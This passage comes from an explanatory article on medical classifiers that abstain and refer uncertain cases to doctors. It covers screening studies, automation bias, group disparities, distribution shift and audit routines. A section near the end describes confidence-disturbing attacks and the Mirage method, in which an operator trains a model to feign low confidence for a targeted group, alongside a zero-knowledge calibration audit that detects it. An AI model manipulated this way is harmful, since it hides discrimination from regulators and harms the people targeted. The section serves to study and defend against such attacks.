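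A hospital that wants to learn such a rule needs true labels that don't come from the doctor's decision, such as biopsy results. If the hospital uses the doctor's decision as the true label, the doctor will appear never to make mistakes. The records should cover cases at every level of confidence, because a doctor's accuracy on rejected cases is a poor guide to their accuracy on the rest. Doctors should also have made these decisions without seeing the classifier's answer.

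The learned rule depends on who made the decisions it was trained on, so it may be wrong for new staff. If the original decision-makers were more accurate for some groups of patients than for others, the rule can carry over that difference. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites recent methods that deal with missing expert decisions, the distribution of work, and experts who vary over time.

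### Evidence from medical screening

Much of the medical evidence comes from simulations. Researchers take a model's output and a doctor's past decision on the same case, then calculate what would have happened if the system had chosen between them.

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, applied this approach to mammograms from the German screening programme. Their system classified an examination as normal if its cancer score fell below a low threshold and as suspicious if it exceeded a high one, and left the rest to the radiologist. They tested it on 2,793 examinations with cancer and 80,058 normal ones from two sites that had supplied no training data, and weighted the results to match a real screening population. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly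 cleared.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI when confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI was less accurate than a radiologist overall, but it did well on the cases where it was confident, so the two together did better than either alone. The AI also correctly classified 63% of examinations as normal without a radiologist.

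The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident classification, including the wrong ones. It also counted only cancers that the screening programme had found, so it cannot show how the system would handle those that both of the programme's readers missed. Vara, a company that employed several of the researchers, funded the study.

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; final version 2023) describes a system called CoDoC. CoDoC uses past records to learn the confidence scores at which clinicians are more likely to be right than the AI. It smooths these estimates, because with few records many different thresholds can appear equally good. It needs only the AI's score, so a hospital can add it to a commercial product that it cannot modify. But it would treat the faint mark and the blurred image in the earlier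 example the same way, because both have a confidence of 0.70.

Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 women in the UK, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. The usual process, with two readers and sometimes a third opinion, had a sensitivity of 67.6% and a specificity of 96.1%. When CoDoC passed cases to the same process, sensitivity was 68.3% and specificity was 96.9%, with about 1.4 fewer human readings per woman.

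On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, CoDoC improved specificity with three of five commercial AI products. With the other two, no rule based on the confidence score could have improved the results significantly. A hospital should therefore check that its doctors and its classifier make different errors before it buys a system to choose between them. These results came from past decisions, and Google DeepMind (2023) described the medical setting as "hypothetical". A study in routine use, such as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, is needed to show how radiologists respond to such a system.

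Some recent work leaves out the people who would receive the rejected cases. Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, compared one network with an ensemble of two on 917 images of single cervical cells. The single network and the ensemble had similar accuracy (96.6% and 97.3%), but the ensemble could answer its most confident 72.8% of cases before making an error, compared with 18.3% for the single network. These last two figures could easily change, because each depends on where a single error falls in the confidence ranking, and the researchers used the test labels to find it.

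No human read the referred cases. When the ensemble classified every image, it made 25 errors, all among the 249 or so images with the lowest confidence scores, so its error rate on those images was about 10%. Passing them to a specialist would reduce errors only if the specialist got fewer than about 10% of them wrong. The ensemble also missed 14 abnormal cells, compared with 10 for the single network. Almost three-quarters of the images were abnormal, whereas most slides in real screening are normal.

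*Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on research, presented at a radiology conference in December 2026, that compared mammogram readings with and without AI. The framework marks each mammogram as a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and suggests that radiologists rely on their own judgement for the uncertain ones. Average sensitivity was 61.7% without AI, 73.3% with standard AI and 95% with the three categories (the article's summary gives 93%). Specificity did not differ significantly.

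This is a large improvement, but Hall does not give the number of radiologists or cases. Without AI, only 66.4% of negative readings were correct. In ordinary screening, where few women have cancer, that share would be close to 100%, so the test set probably contained about as many cancers as normal cases. Radiologists may behave differently when cancer is rare. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, told Hall that the system needs testing in larger studies and on more varied populations.

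### What people infer from an abstention

Simulations on past records assume that people decide a referred case as they would without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians, who read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. They decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, which could occur in any combination.

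Each clinician decided three cases without AI and then six with it. The AI showed half the clinicians all its predictions. For the others, it withheld the wrong ones and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". The researchers used the known diagnoses to decide what to withhold, and also withheld a few correct predictions to make the system more realistic. The table gives the results for the conditions where the prediction was withheld or would have been.

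| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatments, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Missed treatments, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the lack of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it was not such a sign. Alternatively, the predictions that were shown may have drawn attention to the other conditions. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had not used such tools before and by 2 points among those who had.

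The fall in accuracy from 62% to 55% was not statistically significant, and the cases without AI always came first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. But a hospital should allow for a fall of this size. If its doctors' error rate on referred cases rose from 15% to 22%, they would make 66 errors instead of 45, raising total errors from 66 to 87.

In the wildlife experiment, people did better when told that the model had deferred. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 participants 80 images on which the model had deferred, and varied whether they saw the deferral, the model's prediction, both or neither. Participants were right on 58.4% of images when they saw neither and 61.9% when they saw only the deferral, perhaps because they looked harder at images they expected to be difficult. The model withheld its only answer here, whereas the model in the clinical study withheld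 some answers and showed others, which may be why the results differ.

Showing the withheld prediction made people less accurate. Compared with no information, the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when it was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. People already tended to agree with the model's correct predictions, so seeing those predictions could help less. If the effects stayed the same size, the model would have to be right on more than 63% of the deferred images for its predictions to help. It was right on about 58% of all the images it deferred.

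### Whether people accept the advice that remains

Abstaining on some cases can also change how people treat the answers they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this effect. The analysis covered 455 people who each made eight personal finance decisions with advice from an AI. One group received no advice on two randomly chosen decisions, while the other always received advice. The researchers compared how often people in each group switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, when both groups received advice.

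| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High perceived expertise (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two effects was statistically significant, but the fall among the others was not significant by itself. Expertise here means self-rated financial skill. Participants' accuracy before seeing advice did not predict how they responded to abstention.

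Abstention seems to have kept the self-rated experts from becoming less willing to accept advice, rather than making them more willing than they were at the start. When their initial answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time at first and 41% later. Among those who experienced abstentions, acceptance went from 61% to 67%.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute this to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own judgement. The self-rated experts did report less effort when the AI sometimes abstained, but this accounted for only an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the 15-point difference in acceptance. Another difference between the groups may have contributed: where the AI abstained for one group, it advised the other to choose a particular good option, even if the participant had already chosen an equally good one. The researchers found no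 sign that these disagreements caused the decline, but the experiment did not vary them separately from abstention.

The AI's advice was always sound and it abstained at random, so the experiment separates how people react to abstention from any improvement in the advice. In a hospital, accepting the AI's advice more often helps only where the classifier's answers are better than the doctor's.

### How to present a referred case

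The experiments suggest that the hospital should tell a doctor when the classifier has abstained, but not show the label it would have given. If the system checks for several conditions, the notice should name each condition the system has not assessed and prompt the doctor to decide on it separately. The wording of the notice needs testing, since the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study missed treatments despite a clear explanation.

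Explanations can reveal the label too. A doctor who reads that the classifier would have given a label if a lump had been larger can guess that the more likely label was "tumour". The hospital can keep such explanations from influencing the doctor's first judgement by showing them only after the doctor has recorded it.

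## Checking for failures after deployment

The hospital measured its error rates on past cases. After deployment, new cases may differ from the past ones, a good average may hide bad results for a small group, and somebody may tamper with the confidence scores. Any of these can happen while the classifier accepts about as many cases as before.

### New cases that differ from the old ones

Suppose the hospital replaces a scanner and later obtains the true labels for 1,000 images from the new one.

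| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Cases accepted | 700 | 700 |
| Errors among them | 21 (3.0%) | 63 (9.0%) |
| Errors among the 300 rejected cases | 93 (31%) | 97 (32%) |
| Errors in total | 114 | 160 |

Coverage is 70% with both scanners, so a chart of coverage would show no change. This can happen if the new scanner causes the classifier to start abstaining on some easy images and start answering on an equal number of hard ones.

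Lower accuracy explains only part of the rise in errors that get through. Rejection caught 82% of the errors with the old scanner. At that rate, about 29 of the 160 errors would now get through, but 63 do, because the confidence score ranks cases less well than before.

Shin and Kim give one reason why confidence can fail to reveal such a change. The image model ViT-B/16 describes each picture with 768 numbers. For a given picture, a small change in these numbers affects confidence, the largest class probability, only if the change has a component along one direction. The picture can therefore become less typical of its predicted class in the other 767 directions with almost no fall in confidence.

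Rabanser and Papernot tested a cancer classifier on data from a hospital system that had supplied none of its training data. The classifier's accuracy on accepted cases fell further below what a perfect ordering of the cases would achieve, and they conclude that abstention no longer picked out the easy cases.

Coverage does reveal some changes. *Predicted Class Correction* (2026) describes a conformal method that counts an empty set of labels as an abstention. The researchers set its threshold on clean ImageNet photographs, then applied the same threshold to damaged ones. The table's last column is calculated from the published averages.

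| Damage | Severity (out of 5) | No answer | Answers without the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 3 | 6.3% | 10% |
| Brightness | 5 | 10.3% | 17% |
| Contrast | 3 | 17.1% | 28% |
| Out-of-focus blur | 3 | 26.8% | 32% |
| Contrast | 5 | 75.7% | 78% |

A system that stopped answering three-quarters of its cases would be easy to notice. The stronger brightness change is harder to notice because it raises the abstention rate by only four percentage points, while the share of wrong answers rises from 10% to 17%. Even the heavy abstention in the last row gives little protection, because most of the remaining answers are wrong.

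*SHIFT-JEV* (2026) found similar failures in language models used as classifiers. It tested two models in nine changed settings, with three runs each and a target of at most 10% errors among accepted cases. With the smaller model, a threshold on the largest class probability missed the target in 15 of 27 tests, and the error rate averaged 16.0%. A learned uncertainty score missed it in 5 tests, with an average error rate of 6.4%. With the larger model, the largest class probability missed the target in 5 tests and the learned score in 3. For a 5% target, the methods that used only unchanged data usually approved no threshold, so the system answered almost nothing in the changed settings.

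*ShiftGuard* compares five scores on clean CIFAR-10 images but does not test them on changed data. The scores are the largest class probability, entropy, the distance from typical features of the predicted class, and two combinations of these. With 1,000 calibration images and a 5% target, entropy accepted 84.8% of the test images with an error rate of 2.05%. Combining all three signals accepted 80.6% with an error rate of 2.21%, and distance alone accepted only 62.0%. With 250 calibration images, neither distance alone nor the combination of all three could meet the target.

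A hospital that mixes a familiarity score into its confidence score as a precaution may therefore lose coverage on ordinary cases. It can avoid that loss by using the familiarity score separately, as an alarm for unusual inputs.

### Reweighting or replacing the calibration set

The statistical guarantee on the threshold no longer holds when the data change, but if only the mix of inputs has changed, the hospital may be able to reuse its old labels. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that weighting each calibration case by how much more or less common such inputs have become can restore the guarantee.

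For example, suppose 10% of accepted calibration cases came from an old device with a 12% error rate, and the rest came from a device with a 2% error rate. The selective risk is 3.0%. If the old device now supplies 40% of accepted cases, each of its calibration cases gets a weight of 4, and each of the others gets a weight of 2/3. The estimated risk rises to 6.0%, and the hospital can look for a stricter threshold.

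This works only if each kind of input keeps its old error rate and appears in the calibration set. If the calibration set has no images from a new scanner, the hospital has to label some from that scanner.

A new threshold may not help either, because it cannot repair a confidence score that measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves that raising a threshold never lowers accuracy on the accepted cases as long as the model is no more accurate on the newly rejected cases than on those still accepted. Doku's test on film ratings split by time illustrates the problem. When the confidence score was the number of past ratings, three increases in the threshold lowered accuracy, the same number as with random abstention. Scores based on recent data or on disagreement within an ensemble reduced this to one or two, though all these counts are small.

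### Groups that abstention leaves behind

Another invented classifier serves a majority of 900 people and a minority of 100.

| Group | Errors without rejection | Errors among accepted cases | Errors among rejected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 72 of 900 (8%) | 14 of 700 (2%) | 58 of 200 (29%) |
| Minority | 40 of 100 (40%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Everyone | 112 of 1,000 (11.2%) | 29 of 730 (4.0%) | 83 of 270 (31%) |

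Rejection cuts the overall error rate by almost two-thirds, but it raises the minority's error rate from 40% to 50%, because the classifier's most confident predictions for that group are the least accurate. The classifier also classifies only 30% of the minority's cases, compared with 78% of the majority's.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) compares such results with a hypothetical system that accepts the same numbers of correct and incorrect answers but chooses them without regard to group. In this example, that system would accept 79% of each group's correct answers and 26% of its incorrect ones. The minority's error rate would fall to about 18%.

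They explain the difference with the margin, which is the confidence of a prediction, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold removes the margins close to zero. This leaves a tail of confident correct answers and a tail of confident errors, and the error rate depends on their relative sizes. The table shows the effect for three groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

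| Average margin | Error rate without rejection | Error rate after rejecting margins between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 4% |
| 0.25 | 40% | 32% |
| −0.25 | 60% | 68% |

Rejection helps the first group far more than the second and harms the third. Jones and colleagues prove that, for symmetric margin distributions, whether rejection steadily helps or harms depends on the accuracy at full coverage and on a condition on the distribution's shape. Bell curves meet that condition, so for them rejection helps when accuracy at full coverage is above 50% and harms when it is below.

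The invented minority starts with 60% accuracy and still gets worse, so its margins cannot follow a bell curve and must include an extra cluster of confident errors. Jones and colleagues found many such errors in the worst-performing groups of their five datasets. In these datasets, a misleading clue often predicts the label. For example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube in their X-rays, and a model can learn to rely on the tube. It then fails on patients with fluid but no tube, who are the most likely to be undiagnosed.

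Average accuracy rose with abstention on all five datasets, but the worst group's accuracy did not always rise. On photographs labelled by hair colour, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On three other datasets, it rose at some coverages and fell at others. On the fifth, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, halving coverage raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

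### Remedies for unequal groups

Jones and colleagues had more success when they made accuracy similar across groups before adding rejection. They used group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. Abstention then improved accuracy for every group. The method requires a record of each person's group during training, though not afterwards, and it can't help a group that nobody recorded.

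Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, instead adjust a finished classifier. Their rule minimises selective risk while keeping each group's coverage at a level chosen in advance and the share of positive predictions among accepted cases equal across groups. The best rule rejects cases whose predicted probability falls within a range, and the range's centre and width depend on the group. It might be 0.35 to 0.65 for one group and 0.30 to 0.50 for another. Finding these ranges requires only unlabelled cases, so a hospital can collect many even from a small group.

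With enough unlabelled data, the rule comes close to meeting both constraints even if the original classifier is poor. But neither constraint limits a group's error rate. The second constraint can also be wrong for medicine, because if a disease is twice as common in one group, requiring equal shares of positive predictions may force extra errors. Schreuder and Chzhen also warn that their approach assumes people will handle the rejected cases accurately and fairly.

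The hospital could pass every minority case to a doctor until it has a better classifier. With the rejection cost c at 0.2, this would lower the minority's total cost from 29 to 20. But patients in the minority would get no automated answers and might wait longer.

*Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how UK law would treat such differences, using hypothetical cases about credit and reoffending. Even a single threshold for everyone may be indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010 if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

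They compare withholding an uncertain prediction with "selective friction", which shows the prediction with a yellow warning flag. They consider friction legally preferable because everybody goes through the same process and the decision-maker still sees the prediction. The paper is a legal analysis with no experiment, and it leaves open whether friction improves decisions. A prejudiced lender might, for example, use the flag as an excuse to overrule a favourable prediction.

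The legally safer design could also be worse for patients. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, clinicians did worse when they saw predictions that were usually wrong than when the AI withheld them. But those predictions carried no warning flag, so the result doesn't settle the question. A hospital considering friction should test both designs and compare results for each group.

### Disturbed and feigned confidence

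*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (2021), by Galil and El-Yaniv, describes attacks that change a classifier's confidence but not its predicted labels. An attacker could lower the confidence of correct predictions and raise that of wrong ones. The invented classifier would still be right on 88.6% of cases, but many of its 114 errors would move above the threshold.

Testing accuracy alone would miss this, but an audit of accepted cases would show a higher error rate. Defences need the same check. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) notes that a method can improve accuracy under attack and still fail as a selective classifier because its ranking gets worse. The paper therefore tests classifiers on clean, attacked and damaged images.

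A system's operator can also misuse abstention. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly refusing them. The lender makes its model report low confidence for those people, then sends them into a slow and demanding review. Regulators see few refusals, and the model's accuracy looks normal.

To show that this is possible, they developed an attack called Mirage. The lender trains the model as usual on most applicants, but for the targeted group it trains towards nearly even probabilities that slightly favour the true label. With C classes, the target for the true label is

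ε + (1 − ε)/C,

and each other label gets (1 − ε)/C. With two classes and ε at 0.2, the targets are 0.6 and 0.4. The model still picks the right label, but a threshold of 0.80 rejects everyone in the group.

In a test on credit data, the attack targeted applicants under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a home improvement loan, about 2% of the data. Accuracy remained almost unchanged, at 91.8% overall and 93.7% within the group, but the expected calibration error rose from 0.009 to 0.029.

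The attack creates a gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, which an audit can detect. If the model's confidence is 60% for people it classifies correctly 94% of the time, it is badly underconfident about them. The proposed audit runs the model on a reference set of labelled cases, groups the predictions by confidence, and checks that the gap in every group is below a published limit.

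A dishonest lender could report false confidences, and an honest one may not want to reveal its model. The audit therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The lender commits to a fixed model, then proves that the confidences came from it and that every gap is within the limit. The auditor learns only whether the model passed.

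On a laptop, the proof took about 0.42 seconds per case for the credit model, or seven minutes for 1,000 cases. For a larger network that predicts age from photographs, the estimated time was 333 seconds per image, or almost four days for 1,000 images.

The audit works only if the reference set includes enough of the people affected, and Rabanser and colleagues found that detection got worse as they removed these people from it. The gap between accuracy and confidence can also be hard to see when the affected people are averaged with others whose predictions have similar confidence. Suppose a confidence band contains 100 ordinary people and 20 targeted people. For the ordinary people, average confidence is 64% and 64 predictions are correct. For the targeted people, confidence is 60% and 19 predictions are correct. Over the whole band, accuracy is 69% and average confidence is 63%, a gap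 of only 6 points, but for the targeted people alone the gap is 35 points. An auditor who suspects discrimination should therefore check calibration separately for each group.

Failing the audit does not prove bad intent, because models can be miscalibrated by accident. Rabanser and colleagues say that a failure should lead to further investigation.

### A monitoring routine

The hospital's most important check is to draw accepted cases at random and find out whether the classifier's answers were right. The sample must include answers of "no tumour", because missed tumours will never appear in the figures if only patients with a "tumour" answer have a biopsy. The people who label the cases should not see the classifier's answers before labelling them.

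Suppose the hospital wants to detect a rise in the error rate among accepted cases from 3% to 6%. An audit of 300 cases, with an alarm at 15 or more errors, has an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the rate is still 3%, the chance of a false alarm is 3.9%. Raising the chance of detection to 90% takes about 450 cases, with an alarm at 21 or more errors.

Monthly audits of 300 cases have a 38% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. An alarm should therefore lead to a second audit of another 300 cases, with doctors deciding all new cases in the meantime. The chance of two false alarms in a row is about 0.15%.

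A hospital that can label only 100 cases a month can track errors across months with a cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Each month it adds the number of errors minus 4.5, which is halfway between the 3 expected at the old rate and the 6 expected at the higher one. If the total falls below zero, the hospital resets it to zero. Audits with 5, 6, 6, 6 and 6 errors give totals of 0.5, 2, 3.5, 5 and 6.5. No single month is alarming, because 6 or more errors would occur in about 8% of months at the old rate. But an alarm set to go off when the total exceeds 5 does so in the fifth month. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses the same method to track a difference between groups, although only on simulated data.

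Small groups need their own samples. In the example with a minority of 100, a random audit of 300 accepted cases would include only about 12 from the minority. The hospital could check every accepted minority case instead, and weight the results by group size when calculating the overall error rate. UK public bodies also have a legal duty to look for such differences between groups. Sargeant and colleagues cite a Court of Appeal ruling that South Wales Police breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check its facial recognition software for bias. The court did not require proof that the software was biased.

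The hospital should also obtain true labels for some rejected cases and compare them with the answers the classifier would have given. These withheld answers should be wrong much more often than the accepted ones. If the withheld answers for one group are almost always right, the classifier is underconfident about that group, whether by accident or by design. Sargeant and colleagues recommend recording the model's uncertainty, whether it triggered an intervention, and whether and why the person agreed with the prediction.

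Measuring coverage doesn't require labels, so the hospital can track it every week for each group, device and site. The table gives possible rules for a system with a normal coverage of 70% and an error rate of 3%.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Coverage outside 66% to 74% over 1,000 cases | Look for a change in devices, patients or software, and bring the next audit forward |
| Two audits in a row with 15 or more errors in 300, but rejected cases still much worse than accepted ones | Collect a new calibration set and reset the threshold |
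| Two such audits, with similar error rates among accepted and rejected cases | Suspend the classifier until it has a better score or has been retrained |
| Too many errors among one group's accepted cases | Pass that group's cases to doctors and retrain |
| Withheld answers for one group almost always right | Check calibration for that group and find out why its confidence is low |

If the failures began with a software update, rolling back to the old version may be quicker than retraining. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) treats monitoring as a choice among actions such as collecting labels, rolling back and retraining. It uses a continually updated bound on the risk to limit how long the system runs unverified.

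Repairs can take more labels than the audits that reveal the problem. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) tested a monitor for safety classifiers. The monitor counts cases with a low estimated chance of being right and then triggers labelled audits. With at most 1,200 labels per episode, the system recovered from 79 of 100 episodes of changed data. Allowing larger audits raised this to 87. The hospital should therefore budget for more labels than its routine audits need and be prepared to work without the classifier. It should resume automatic answers only after a threshold has passed the Clopper-Pearson procedure on newly labelled cases.
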